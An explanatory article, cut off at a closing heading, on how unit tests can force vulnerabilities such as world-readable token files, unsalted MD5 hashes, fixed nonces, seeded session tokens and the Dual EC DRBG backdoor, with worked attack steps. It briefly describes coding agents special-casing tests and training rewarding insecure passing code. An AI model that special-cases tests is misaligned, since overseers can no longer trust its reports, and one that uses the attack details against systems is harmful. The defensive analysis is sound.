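# How unit tests can require insecure or backdoored code

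## When a unit test requires a vulnerability

A unit test is a small program that runs one part of a larger program and checks the result. Developers group unit tests into test suites and run them after every change to catch mistakes before users encounter them. Because only some programs pass a suite, it also serves as a specification for any person or AI model whose code has to pass.

Usually, some of the programs that pass a unit test are secure. But a test may reject every secure program if whoever writes it makes a mistake, copies an old and unsafe behavior of the software into it, or wants the software to be weak. Code can then pass only if it contains a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker can exploit. A vulnerability planted on purpose as a hidden way in is usually called a backdoor.

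### The parts of a test

The Python function below stores a token (a secret string that works like a password) in a file and logs that it has done so. Its test follows.

```python
from pathlib import Path
from tempfile import TemporaryDirectory
from unittest import TestCase
from unittest.mock import Mock

def save_token(token, path, log):
    path.touch(mode=0o600)      # create the file, closed to other users
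    path.write_text(token)
    log("token saved")

class SaveTokenTest(TestCase):
    def setUp(self):
        self.folder = TemporaryDirectory()
        self.path = Path(self.folder.name) / "token.txt"

    def tearDown(self):
        self.folder.cleanup()

    def test_save(self):
        log = Mock()
        save_token("abc123", self.path, log)
        self.assertEqual(self.path.read_text(), "abc123")
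        log.assert_called_once_with("token saved")
```

The last two lines are assertions, conditions that must be true for the test to pass. The string `"abc123"` in the first assertion is a pinned output, an exact expected value. `setUp` prepares the fixture, here an empty temporary folder, and `tearDown` removes it. In *unittest*, Python's built-in testing library, a fixture is all the preparation a test needs, which can include a temporary database or a running server.

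`log` is a mock, a stand-in for a real component, in this case the real log. Mocks from Python's *unittest.mock* accept any call the code makes, record it and return a value the tester chose. The assertion on `log` passes only if the function called it exactly once, with exactly that message.

The number `0o600` is a Unix permission code. Its three digits apply to the file's owner, the owner's group and everybody else; 6 means read and write, 4 means read only, 0 means nothing. Suppose a programmer forgets the `touch` line. Python then creates the file with the system's default permissions, on many Linux machines `0o644`, and every user of the machine can read the token. The test still passes. Now suppose somebody adds one more assertion:

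```python
self.assertEqual(self.path.stat().st_mode & 0o777, 0o644)
```

`save_token` can pass the test only if it is insecure, because the assertions together require it to store the token in plain text in a file that everyone can read.

Giving a secret file permissions this loose is an example of CWE-732, incorrect permission assignment for a critical resource, in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the MITRE Corporation's catalogue of software and hardware weakness types. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* distinguishes a weakness, an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities, from a vulnerability, an instance of it in a particular product that somebody can exploit. In the example, the code has the weakness, but nobody can exploit it during the test because Python closes the temporary folder to other users. It becomes exploitable when the same code writes a real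 token into an ordinary folder on a shared computer.

If the author of the extra line wanted to be sure that the program can read its file back, `read_text` already checks that. A line about permissions could instead be this one, which passes only when nobody except the owner has any access:

```python
self.assertEqual(self.path.stat().st_mode & 0o077, 0)
```

### The passing set

The passing set *P(T)* of a test suite *T* is the set of all programs that pass every test in *T*. *S* is the set of secure programs. In the example, a program is in *S* if no other user of the machine can learn the token from it.

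*T* forces a vulnerability when at least one program passes it but no secure program does, that is, when *P(T)* is not empty and *P(T)* ∩ *S* = ∅. *T* permits a vulnerability when *P(T)* contains both secure and insecure programs. The original test of `save_token` permitted a vulnerability, and adding the line with `0o644` made the suite force one.

When vulnerable code passes a unit test, the test usually permits the vulnerability rather than requiring it. Even tests that developers wrote to check security can do this. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026) discards the tests from an earlier collection of known vulnerabilities because many of those tests inspect the program's source text, for instance by searching the repaired file for a keyword. A program that is still vulnerable can pass such a test if someone adds a comment containing the keyword.

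Adding tests never enlarges the passing set, because a program that passes both *T* and *U* must lie in both *P(T)* and *P(U)*. Adding good security tests therefore can't fix a suite that forces a flaw. Putting the `0o077` line next to the `0o644` line, for example, would create a suite that no program can pass, so someone has to change or delete a test.

Tests that are harmless individually can also force a flaw in combination. Code can keep the file private and still pass an assertion that it contains the token `abc123`, or encrypt the token and still pass an assertion that everybody may read the file. Code that passes both assertions must expose the token, so a reviewer who judges each assertion separately could approve both.

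*Software Entropy* (Fotinós and Cabral, 2026) formally defines the set of passing programs as all valid programs up to a fixed length that pass every test. Of the *W* programs in this set, *W*₊ are innocuous variations and *W*₋ are harmful. The paper measures how much freedom a suite leaves as log *W*, which is zero when only one program passes. Harm here covers any undesired behaviour, but the same split can be applied to security. A suite forces a vulnerability when no passing program is secure, which corresponds to *W*₊ = 0.

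Nobody can compute the split in general. Fotinós and Cabral cite Rice's theorem, by which no algorithm can decide, for every program, a non-trivial property of what the program does on all possible inputs. Running the tests shows only whether a given program passes. Showing that a suite *forces* a flaw requires reasoning about its assertions. In the token file example, every program that passes is insecure because the test checks for the insecure result.

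### Why a test seldom dictates an algorithm

Most assertions check a few results and leave open how the program reaches them. Take a test that calls `add(2, 3)` and expects 5, then calls `add(10, -4)` and expects 6. This function passes:

```python
def add(a, b):
    return {(2, 3): 5, (10, -4): 6}[(a, b)]
```

It contains no addition, only a lookup table of the two answers, and it crashes on every other input. For any finite list of fixed inputs and expected outputs somebody can write such a table. Writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected answers for them alone goes by the name of special-casing. (Tests that draw fresh random inputs on each run make it much harder, since there is no fixed list to copy.)

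Even without lookup tables, an enormous number of programs can fit a handful of examples. *SynGuar* (Wang, Baluta and colleagues, 2021) studies software that writes a program from examples of input and output. In its illustration, the task is to put commas between the first four words of a text, using a tiny language that can do little more than cut, join and change the case of strings. About 10⁴² programs in that language fit the first example, about 10¹² fit the first three, 304,128 fit the first four, and 18 fit the first twelve. Given only the first two examples, the software produced a program that took the first two characters as the first word, because the first separator happened to come after two characters in both examples.

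They also ask how many examples would be enough. By a classical result that they use, any program that fits *m* independently drawn examples will, with probability at least 1 − δ, be wrong on at most a fraction ε of further inputs, provided that

*m* > (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)),

where |*H*| is the number of candidate programs. With 18 candidates, an error of at most 5% and a confidence of 98%, that is 20 × (2.89 + 3.91), or 137 more examples on top of the twelve. Few unit tests contain 149 examples of one function. And the guarantee is about inputs drawn in the same way as the examples, which is small comfort in security, where an attacker goes looking for exactly the inputs that nobody tried.

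Research on automatic program repair, in which a tool edits a faulty program until its tests pass, met the same problem in full-size software. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) treats test suites as input-output specifications that typically define the intended behaviour only partly. Patches that pass all the developers' tests but are still wrong are called "overfitting patches". *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites one study of C programs in which they made up 73% to 81% of patches, and another of three repair techniques in which they made up 92% to 98%. The rates from these old tools do not carry over to current coding models, but the cause, incomplete tests, does.

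For forced vulnerabilities this cuts both ways. Consider a function `show` that wraps a visitor's comment in a paragraph of a web page, and a test with this assertion:

```python
self.assertEqual(show("<script>go()</script>"),
                 "<p><script>go()</script></p>")
```

The natural solution is to put the text between the two tags unchanged. Any visitor can then post a script that runs in other visitors' browsers, which is cross-site scripting, CWE-79. Yet a secure program can pass too:

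```python
import html

def show(text):
    if text == "<script>go()</script>":
        return "<p><script>go()</script></p>"
    return "<p>" + html.escape(text) + "</p>"
```

It lets through the one string from the test, which is harmless as long as the page has no dangerous function called `go`, and neutralizes everything else. Hardly anyone would write this except to pass the test. A test can therefore force a vulnerability either strictly or practically. A strictly forced vulnerability is one that every passing program has, at least in the environment where the test runs, such as the readable token file. The definition is limited to that environment because a program could detect that it is being tested and behave differently elsewhere. A practically forced vulnerability is one that every natural solution has, though a contrived program could pass without it, as with `show`.

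In Fotinós and Cabral's notation, the difference concerns μ, the probability that programmers who have to pass the tests will write a given program. Practical forcing means that secure programs exist in *P(T)* but have almost no weight under μ. It therefore depends partly on which people or models write the code. A programmer or model that readily special-cases the tests may avoid the flaw, but with code that nobody would want to maintain.

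A better test of `show` would check the formatting that the site wants to keep and leave the handling of scripts to the program:

```python
self.assertEqual(show("hello"), "<p>hello</p>")
self.assertNotIn("<script", show("<script>go()</script>"))
```

These lines accept the ordinary secure solution, which calls `html.escape` on every comment, and they no longer reward the flaw. They do not prove that a program is secure, because scripts can enter a page by other routes.

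### What a test can constrain

The most familiar assertions check what a function returns. They can require an exact value, a value with some property, or that the function stop with a particular error. If a test uses only a few fixed inputs, code can pass by special-casing them, so a flaw is often the only practical way to pass such a test but not the only possible way.

Unit tests can use mocks to check how a program calls other components. Python's `assert_called_once_with` requires exactly one call with the specified arguments, so if one of those arguments is unsafe, a program that uses a safe one fails the test. `assert_any_call` is looser and passes if the expected call occurred at any point. A mock can also require an unsafe request by returning a result only in reply to it, so a program that makes the safe request doesn't get the result it needs.

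A test can also constrain the program's environment. The fixture determines which files, accounts and servers the program has access to, and an assertion can then check what the program leaves behind, as the permission check did. Strict forcing is easier here than through returned values because the lasting state of a file or an account can itself be the flaw. Tests that search the source code also belong here, since they treat the program's own text as a file to inspect.

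Fourth, a test can require a vulnerability by limiting running time. If the test stops a program after a fixed number of milliseconds, a protective step that needs longer cannot finish, even if its result would have been correct.

A unit test can constrain only behavior that it can check, so many kinds of vulnerability are hard to require with any test.

### How such tests arise and who has to pass them

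Legacy behaviour is probably the most innocent source of tests that require a vulnerability. A developer who inherits a program without tests may run it and copy its output into assertions to guard against accidental changes. If the program created its token file with `0o644`, the test will fail when someone changes that mode. Automatic tools do this at scale. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018) ran EvoSuite, a test generator for Java programs, on versions of software with known bugs. The generated assertions were right for inputs that the program handled correctly but wrong for inputs that triggered the bug, so a repaired program would fail them.

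A test can also require a vulnerability by mistake. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a report by the Qwen language model team, includes tests whose expected output contains a typing error, so a program that spells the output correctly fails. Such tests are called overspecified because they demand something the task description does not, and so reject correct solutions. A misspelt message is harmless, but the same kind of error can put a wrong digit in a permission code, and the test could then require insecure permissions.

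The Qwen Team builds its training tasks from changes that developers made to public projects, and validates each test by checking that it fails before the change and passes after it. The team notes that this does not guarantee that the test matches the task. A change that opened the token file to all users could come with a test that meets both conditions.

Someone with permission to edit the tests can plant a vulnerability by changing one expected value. The next person to work on the function then writes the flaw in good faith to make the test pass. The XZ Utils backdoor of 2024 instead used a test file to hide code that was already written. According to the US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2024-3094 Detail*, the build process of this compression software extracted a prebuilt object file from a disguised test file. No test there required a programmer to write anything.

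How strongly a test can force a vulnerability into code depends on who has to pass it. Many projects refuse new code until the whole suite passes, but a developer can still argue that the test is wrong. Convention makes this a little harder, since the Python documentation, for example, recommends keeping tests in separate files, partly to reduce the temptation to change a test to fit the code without good reason. This is good advice when the test is correct, but it also protects incorrect tests. A coding agent, an AI model that edits and runs software by itself, is often simply told to make the tests pass, and the test files may be locked. Models respond to this in different ways, from reporting the conflict to special-casing the test.

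A model in training may have nobody to tell when a test requires a vulnerability. Under a pass/fail reward, a model gets a reward only when its code passes the tests, and training makes the rewarded kind of answer more likely. *The Verification Horizon* distinguishes false positives, where an incorrect solution passes, from false negatives, where a correct one fails; both push training in the wrong direction. A test that strictly forces a vulnerability produces both. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at `save_token` under the `0o644` assertion, and six create a private file while two create one readable by everyone. The six get no reward and the two get the full reward. If the flaw is only practically forced, a program that special-cases the test gets the same reward as an insecure one, so the trainers cannot tell from the reward alone which habit the model is learning.

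## Expected values that only weak cryptography produces

A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a digest, a short string of fixed length from which nobody can work back to the input except by guessing. Websites store a hash of each password instead of the password itself, so that a thief who copies the database still has to guess. MD5, a hash function from the early 1990s, is a bad choice for this, and the following test requires it:

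```python
def test_hash(self):
    self.assertEqual(hash_password("password"),
                     "5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99")
```

The expected value is the MD5 digest of the word `password`, which is 128 bits written as 32 hexadecimal characters. A function with the single line `return hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()` passes the test.

### Why a modern password hash fails the test

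A developer who swaps in bcrypt or Argon2id, two hash functions made for passwords, will see the test fail. The expected value has the wrong length, since bcrypt returns 60 characters and the usual Python library for Argon2id returns 97 by default. Both functions also hash the password with a salt, a random value that stays readable in the result so that the program can check the password later. Each call generates a new salt, so hashing `password` twice gives two different strings, and no single expected value matches both.

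If the developer fixes the salt and cuts the Argon2id result down to 128 bits, the function returns the same 32 characters every time, but they still don't match the digest in the test. *The Birthday Problem and the Birthday Person Problem* (2026) gives the number of possible MD5 digests as 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A function unrelated to MD5 therefore produces the expected digest with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. Finding a fixed salt that produces it by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts.

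MD5's well-known collisions, pairs of inputs with the same digest, don't help the developer pass the test with a different function. Even a blind search finds an MD5 collision after about 2⁶⁴ attempts, because any two of the digests may match, whereas the developer has to produce one particular value.

If passwords are stored as MD5 hashes, a thief who has the database can hash likely passwords and compare the results. The guesses are based on how people are known to choose passwords. *ARMOR* (2026), which tests a way of strengthening plain MD5 and SHA hashes, samples up to a million target passwords from RockYou, a large list of leaked real passwords, and attacks them with wordlists, patterns and rules for varying words. Each guess takes very little computation with MD5, while Argon2id and bcrypt are deliberately slow. In the CWE catalogue, CWE-328 (use of a weak hash) and CWE-916 (a password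 hash with insufficient computational effort) both apply.

### A stronger hash without a salt

Replacing MD5 with SHA-256, a newer hash function with no known practical break, repairs less than it seems to:

```python
self.assertEqual(hash_password("password"),
    "5e884898da28047151d0e56f8dc62927"
    "73603d0d6aabbdd62a11ef721d1542d8")
```

This is the SHA-256 digest of `password` alone. A program that adds a random salt hashes a different input on each call, so its digest matches with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. The test therefore rules out salting without mentioning a salt. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026), in *SPLASH*, use the same case as their opening example of insecure code that passes its unit test.

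The weakness is CWE-759, use of a one-way hash without a salt. Users with the same password have the same digest, so an attacker who steals the database can see which digests come from popular passwords. The attacker can also hash a list of likely passwords once, before stealing anything, and then look up every stolen digest in the resulting table. Testing ten million guesses against a million accounts this way takes ten million hash computations. If every account has its own salt, it takes ten million computations per account, or ten trillion in total, and the attacker can't start until they have the salts.

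*Overcoming Copyright Barriers in Corpus Distribution Through Non-Reversible Hashing* (2026) addresses this problem for copyrighted novels published with each word replaced by its SHA-256 digest. Because anyone can obtain a table of the digests of every word in a language, the paper calls the plain version trivial to break and shortens the digests until several words share each one. This fix would not work for passwords, because several passwords would then open the same account.

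A test may also hard-code the expected digest of a password joined to a constant salt. Code that passes has the weakness CWE-760, use of a one-way hash with a predictable salt. The salt makes precomputed tables for other sites useless, but an attacker can build one new table and use it against every user of this site.

To check that password storage works, a test has no need of an expected digest:

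```python
def test_password(self):
    stored = hash_password("blue teapot")
    self.assertTrue(verify_password("blue teapot", stored))
    self.assertFalse(verify_password("red teapot", stored))
    self.assertNotEqual(stored, hash_password("blue teapot"))
```

The first assertion checks that the program can verify a password against what it stored. The second requires it to reject a wrong password. The third requires two hashes of the same password to differ, which rules out every unsalted hash. bcrypt and Argon2id pass, and so will whatever replaces them. Some insecure programs also pass, including one that uses salted MD5 and one that stores the password in plain text followed by a few random characters. A team that has chosen Argon2id can add an assertion that `stored` begins with `$argon2id$`, the label that the function includes in its output.

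### One visible vector or many hidden ones

Cryptographers call an input together with its correct output a test vector. Both tests above contain one vector, in plain view, and a lookup table with one entry satisfies it:

```python
hasher = argon2.PasswordHasher()

def hash_password(password):
    if password == "password":
        return "5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99"
    return hasher.hash(password)
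```

Code can pass the test by returning the pinned MD5 digest for `password` and using Argon2id for every other password, as long as the function that verifies passwords makes the same exception. This adds little risk, because an attacker would guess `password` first anyway. The pinned digest therefore forces MD5 in practice but does not strictly require it. More visible test vectors would not change that, because the code could make exceptions for them too.

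A test that draws its inputs at random leaves nothing to tabulate:

```python
for _ in range(100):
    password = random_password()
    self.assertEqual(hash_password(password),
        hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest())
```

If a program differs from MD5 on a fraction ε of the inputs that `random_password` can produce, it passes *n* random draws with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 5% and *n* = 100, this probability is about 0.6%. A program that never computes MD5 would have to match the digest by chance on all 100 draws, with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ each time.

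A programmer who knows that `random_password` always returns 16 hexadecimal characters can write a program that computes MD5 for strings of that form and Argon2id for all others. The program passes every time and still protects nearly every real user, because users rarely choose passwords of that form. Hiding how the test generates its inputs prevents this in practice. The programmer then has to infer the function from the task description or a single published example, and the surest way to pass is to implement it for every input. Certification laboratories check cryptographic products against test vectors in much the same way, and these products once included Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator with a suspected backdoor.

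### Pinned ciphertext

Encryption, unlike hashing, is reversible for whoever has the key. It too needs a fresh value for each message, usually called a nonce (a number used once) or an initialization vector, IV for short. A test that pins the encrypted text leaves no room for one:

```python
def test_encrypt(self):
    key = bytes(range(16))
    message = bytes.fromhex("00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff")
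    self.assertEqual(encrypt(key, message).hex(),
                     "69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a")
```

AES, the standard cipher, encrypts blocks of 16 bytes, and a mode of operation determines how a program applies it to longer messages. The expected result here is 16 bytes long, the same length as the message, so it has no room for the random nonce that the recipient would need to decrypt it. Two ordinary programs pass. One uses ECB mode, which encrypts each block separately without a nonce. The other uses CBC mode, which combines the first block with an initialization vector (IV) before encrypting it, and sets the IV to zero, which leaves the block unchanged. A test with a longer expected value could include a nonce at the front, but any program that passes without a lookup table would have to use that same nonce in the test, and the natural way to do that is to write it into the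 code.

What an attacker learns depends on the encryption mode. ECB, an instance of CWE-327 (use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm), encrypts identical message blocks to identical ciphertext blocks. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025), a study of cryptographic mistakes in software that connects AI models to outside tools, describes how these repeated patterns leak the message's structure. CBC with a constant IV (CWE-329) reveals when two messages begin the same way.

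The damage is worst in modes such as CTR and GCM, which derive a stream of bits *k* from the key and the nonce and combine it with the message by exclusive or (⊕). If the nonce repeats under the same key, CWE-323, so does *k*. Two messages *m*₁ and *m*₂ then give

*c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = (*m*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*m*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂,

and the key has dropped out. An attacker who knows or guesses one of the messages can read the other. There are deterministic modes, such as AES-SIV, that give away only whether two messages are identical. A pinned ciphertext from one of these does much less harm, although an eavesdropper who sees the same ciphertext every morning may still learn something from it.

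Again a round trip does the job, together with a check that two encryptions of one message differ:

```python
    sealed = encrypt(key, message)
    self.assertEqual(decrypt(key, sealed), message)
    self.assertNotEqual(sealed, encrypt(key, message))
```

### Pinned session tokens

After a login, a website gives the browser a session token, and whoever presents the token counts as logged in. Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, summarise the US government's guidelines on digital identity as calling for random session IDs with at least 64 bits. Random output is awkward to test, and a developer may be tempted to make it repeatable:

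```python
def test_token(self):
    random.seed(0)
    self.assertEqual(new_token(),
                     "e3e70682c2094cac629f6fbed82c07cd")
```

The token's 128 bits are more than enough, but Python's `random` module produces exactly this value after `seed(0)`. The `secrets` module, which is designed for passwords and tokens, takes its randomness from the operating system and ignores the seed, so a program that uses `secrets.token_hex(16)` has a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of passing. The natural way to pass is to format the result of `random.getrandbits(128)`.

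The tokens are predictable even on the live site, where nobody calls `seed(0)` and they look random. This weakness is CWE-338, use of a cryptographically weak pseudo-random number generator. The generator behind `random`, the Mersenne Twister, has an internal state of 624 32-bit numbers, and every token reveals four of them. An attacker who requests 156 tokens in a row can reconstruct the state, compute the tokens the next visitors will receive, and use their accounts without a password.

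The test is worse without the `random.seed(0)` line, because the program must then seed its own generator with a constant (CWE-336). The site will issue the same tokens in the same order after every restart, so an attacker who records them once can predict them after later restarts.

A safer test can use the seed for the opposite purpose:

```python
    random.seed(0)
    first = new_token()
    random.seed(0)
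    self.assertNotEqual(first, new_token())
```

Code that draws its tokens from the shared `random` generator returns the same token twice and fails, while code that uses `secrets` passes. Insecure code that uses a private generator seeded with the time of day would also pass, so somebody still has to read the function.

### When a pinned value does no harm

The ciphertext in the test of `encrypt` is a worked example from the AES standard. It would be the right expected value in a test of a function that encrypts a single block as one component of a secure mode of operation. An expected value fixes only what one function returns, so whether it creates a vulnerability depends on how the rest of the program uses the result.

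Checksums are the clearest harmless case. *IBLTs Measure Before They Decode* (2026) compares copies of the same data in different database systems, which requires the systems to compute identical digests, byte for byte. MD5 is built into all four systems that the paper lists (MySQL, PostgreSQL, Oracle and SQL Server), so the method uses 56 bits of an MD5 digest. There is no secret to guess, and a test that expects an exact digest helps keep the digests identical across systems. This use is harmless only as long as differences between the copies are accidental. By the birthday calculation, someone who wants two different rows with the same 56 bits needs only about 2²⁸ attempts (some 270 million), which is little work for a laptop.

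MD5 can even have a legitimate place in a login system. A site that has stored MD5 digests for years cannot convert them to Argon2id hashes of the passwords, because it doesn't know the passwords. It can wait until a user logs in, compare the MD5 digest of what the user typed with the old record, and, if they agree, replace the record with an Argon2id hash. The program needs a correct MD5 function for this, and the test can check that the old digest disappears:

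```python
def test_old_account(self):
    old = "5f4dcc3b5aa765d61d8327deb882cf99"
    user = Account(stored=old)
    self.assertTrue(log_in(user, "password"))
    self.assertNotEqual(user.stored, old)
    self.assertTrue(log_in(user, "password"))
```

The same reasoning weakens the case against the first test in this section. That test forces `hash_password` to return an MD5 digest, which is insecure on its own, but an application can pass the test and still be safe if it feeds the digest into Argon2id, with a salt, before storing anything. A second test that expects the MD5 digest in the database record rules this out. When a test pins a function's output, the function's callers therefore matter as much to a reviewer as the function itself.

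Some uses of hashes look like checksums but are closer to password storage. *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026) replaces sensitive words in medical texts with digests, in some configurations MD5, and argues that recovering a short, high-entropy medical term from its digest remains difficult. The paper also acknowledges that unkeyed hashes let an attacker precompute the digests of common words. This weakness seems more important than the claimed difficulty, because the names of diseases and drugs are in dictionaries. A unit test that expects a specific unkeyed digest would preserve the leak, since switching to a keyed hash would make the test fail.

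### Which hash functions models choose without such a test

Coding models seldom use MD5 for passwords unprompted. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) tested seven tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, on 81 Python tasks each and found no program that used MD5 or a similarly insecure hash function. However, many programs hashed passwords with SHA-256 (the paper gives no exact number), and many of those that hashed passwords added no salt unless the prompt asked for one. The study also counted 210 cases of insufficiently protected credentials (CWE-522), most of them passwords in plain text, even though every prompt aimed at that weakness mentioned hashing. That count is approximate because GPT-4o detected the cases. The models date from about 2024.

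Newer models do better. Singh and colleagues had five coding assistants, with models such as GPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each write a login system under four prompts. Only one of the 20 programs used plain SHA, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote it under the prompt that didn't mention security. The others used functions made for passwords. The study marks most of the programs as lacking explicit salt generation, but this isn't necessarily a flaw, since the usual library functions generate a salt automatically.

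In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, Rashidi (2026) found a strong password hash in every relevant sample from nine open-weight models, and bare MD5 or SHA-1 in none. Of the six human answers from the programming forum Stack Overflow, one used a strong hash. Six answers is a small sample for comparison, and some may predate current advice. The detector searched for text patterns, so it could confirm that `bcrypt` appeared in a program but not that the program used it correctly.

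The older record looks worse, but its counts may include harmless code. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined real ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Of the 264 conversations whose code involved hash functions, 54 triggered at least one security rule, mostly because of MD5. The general rule against MD5 matched 33 pieces of Python code, but the narrower rule against MD5 *as a password hash* matched only two. The rest may include checksums and other harmless uses, which a search for the function's name cannot distinguish from dangerous ones.

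Outside password storage, models still write the constants that pinned values require, even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.5, with its reasoning mode off, for Java programs covering 12 cryptographic and secure-connection tasks. Of the 1,019 valid programs, 373 (36.6%) misused a security function. The study checked for misuses including constant salts, predictable IVs and constant seeds for random generators. Deriving keys from passwords was among the riskiest tasks, while the study detected no misuse in random number generation. A general instruction to write secure, modern code lowered the misuse rate by 18.9 percentage points.

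These defaults affect what one can conclude from a model's code. If a current model hashes passwords with MD5 under a test that expects a specific MD5 digest, the test is very probably the reason, and running the same task without the test would confirm it. A constant salt is weaker evidence of the test's influence, because the model may well have written one without the test.

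## Dual EC DRBG: a certification test tied to a suspected backdoor

Dual EC DRBG (short for "deterministic random bit generator") is a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random seed into a long stream of random-looking numbers. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included it in its standard SP 800-90, along with three other generators. Its formula contains two constants, *P* and *Q*, and whoever chose them could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the output. Vendors who wanted a US government certificate for their Dual EC code had to pass a test that compared the code's output with fixed expected values, which code using its own *P* and *Q* could not produce.

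### How the generator works

*P* and *Q* are points on an elliptic curve. On P-256, the most widely used of the three curves in the standard, a point is a pair of whole numbers (*x*, *y*) that satisfies

*y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b* (mod *p*),

where *p* is a prime slightly below 2²⁵⁶ and *b* is a constant. A special addition rule turns any two points into a third, and *sP* means the sum of *s* copies of *P*. A computer calculates *sP* quickly, but no known method recovers *s* from *P* and *sP* in a practical amount of time.

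The generator keeps a secret 256-bit state, *s*. Project Bullrun's *Description of Dual EC*, from a website cryptographers built to document the algorithm, gives the steps for each block of output. Here *x*(·) is the *x*-coordinate of a point.

1. Replace *s* with *x*(*sP*).
2. Compute *r* = *x*(*sQ*) from the new state.
3. Drop the 16 most significant bits of *r* and output the other 240 bits, which make 30 bytes.

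Software can also mix additional input, such as the current time, into the state before each request. A 2007 revision of the standard added one more state update at the end of each request.

A toy version with small numbers has the same structure if powers replace multiples, so that *P*ˢ takes the place of *sP*:

```python
PRIME, P, Q = 23, 10, 5

class Generator:
    def __init__(self, seed):
        self.s = seed

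    def next(self):
        self.s = pow(P, self.s, PRIME)     # P to the power s, modulo 23
        return pow(Q, self.s, PRIME)       # the toy drops no bits
```

With the seed 4, the state becomes 18 and then 9, and the outputs are 6 and 11.

### Recovering the state from the output

In the toy example, *P* equals *Q*³, because 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. Someone who knows the exponent 3 and sees the output 6 can compute 6³ = 216, which leaves a remainder of 9, the generator's next state. This works because 6 is *Q*¹⁸, so its cube is (*Q*¹⁸)³ = (*Q*³)¹⁸ = *P*¹⁸, which the generator computes to update its state. The attacker can then predict every later output.

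In the real generator, the secret is a number *d* with *P* = *dQ*. Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, presented the attack at the Crypto conference in August 2007. Their paper, *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, describes the following steps for an attacker who knows *d* and sees one full block of output.

1. Try all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 values of the 16 missing bits. About half of them give the *x*-coordinate of a point on the curve, which leaves some 2¹⁵ candidate points *R*.
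2. Multiply each candidate by *d*. For the correct one, *R* = *sQ*, so *dR* = *d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*, and the *x*-coordinate of *sP* is the next state.
3. Compute the next output from each candidate state and discard the candidates that disagree with the next two bytes.

The attack therefore needs 32 bytes, 30 to find the candidates and two to choose among them. Project Bullrun's *The basic back door* says that for P-256 this takes an average of 2¹⁵ point reconstructions and 2¹⁵ multiplications on the curve, which any computer can do easily. Shumow and Ferguson tried the attack with a *Q* they had generated themselves, so that they knew the secret, and report that 32 bytes identified the state in every experiment. They may have been a little lucky, because a wrong candidate matches two bytes with probability 2⁻¹⁶, so among 2¹⁵ candidates an average of 0.5 wrong ones should remain. Checking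 a few more bytes would rule these out.

An attacker can often see that much output. TLS, the protocol that protects web connections, sends some random numbers openly and uses others as secret keys, and a server may draw both from the same generator. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) summarise attacks that they and other researchers ran on several TLS libraries after replacing the official points with points whose secret they knew. On a 16-processor cluster, the attack on the C version of BSAFE, a commercial library from RSA Security, took at most about two and a half seconds. The Java version revealed only 28 consecutive bytes, so the attacker had to guess 32 bits instead of 16, and the worst case rose to 64 minutes.

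### The validation test

FIPS 140-2 was the US government's security standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software components that do a product's encryption. Federal agencies could use only certified modules to protect sensitive data, so vendors had a strong reason to get their modules certified. Before a module could be certified, an accredited laboratory had to check that its algorithms produced the correct outputs.

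*The NIST SP 800-90 Deterministic Random Bit Generator Validation System (DRBGVS)* (Hall, 2009) specifies this check for random number generators. The vendor chooses which of the four generators to submit, and the laboratory's software writes a file of test cases for each. A Dual EC case names a curve and a hash function and contains 15 trials. Each trial supplies every input, including a nonce and the entropy input, which in normal use would come from an unpredictable source. The vendor's code starts the generator, produces one block without printing it, then produces and prints another. In one variant, it also reseeds the generator between the two blocks. Each trial in the file ends with the line `ReturnedBits = ?`, and the code passes if it fills in the expected bits.

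For the toy generator, such a trial could look like this:

```python
def test_generator(self):
    g = Generator(seed=4)
    g.next()                          # not compared
    self.assertEqual(g.next(), 11)
```

A developer who distrusts *Q* = 5 and replaces it with 7 gets 15 instead of 11 and fails the test, although the rest of the code is correct. Among the values from 1 to 22, only *Q* = 5 gives 11. On P-256, the supplied inputs also determine the state, so only the choice of points can change the output. A developer who keeps *P* and picks another *Q* at random has about a 2⁻²⁴⁰ chance per trial of matching the expected 240 bits.

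The comparison cannot reveal whether anyone knows *d*, because the correct output is the same either way. Hall writes that the system is meant to test conformance to SP 800-90 "rather than provide a measure of a product's security", and that the tests should help detect accidental errors but are not designed to catch a vendor who deliberately misrepresents conformance. Such a vendor could take the test with NIST's points and ship a product that uses others. In this report's terms, the test therefore forced the use of the official points practically, but not strictly.

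Certification did not require anyone to use Dual EC. In a comment on the news site LWN, DavidJohnston (2014, *A new Dual EC DRBG flaw*) pointed out that FIPS 140-2 required a generator from SP 800-90 but accepted any of the four. A vendor could submit one of the other three and never receive the Dual EC file.

### The clause behind the test

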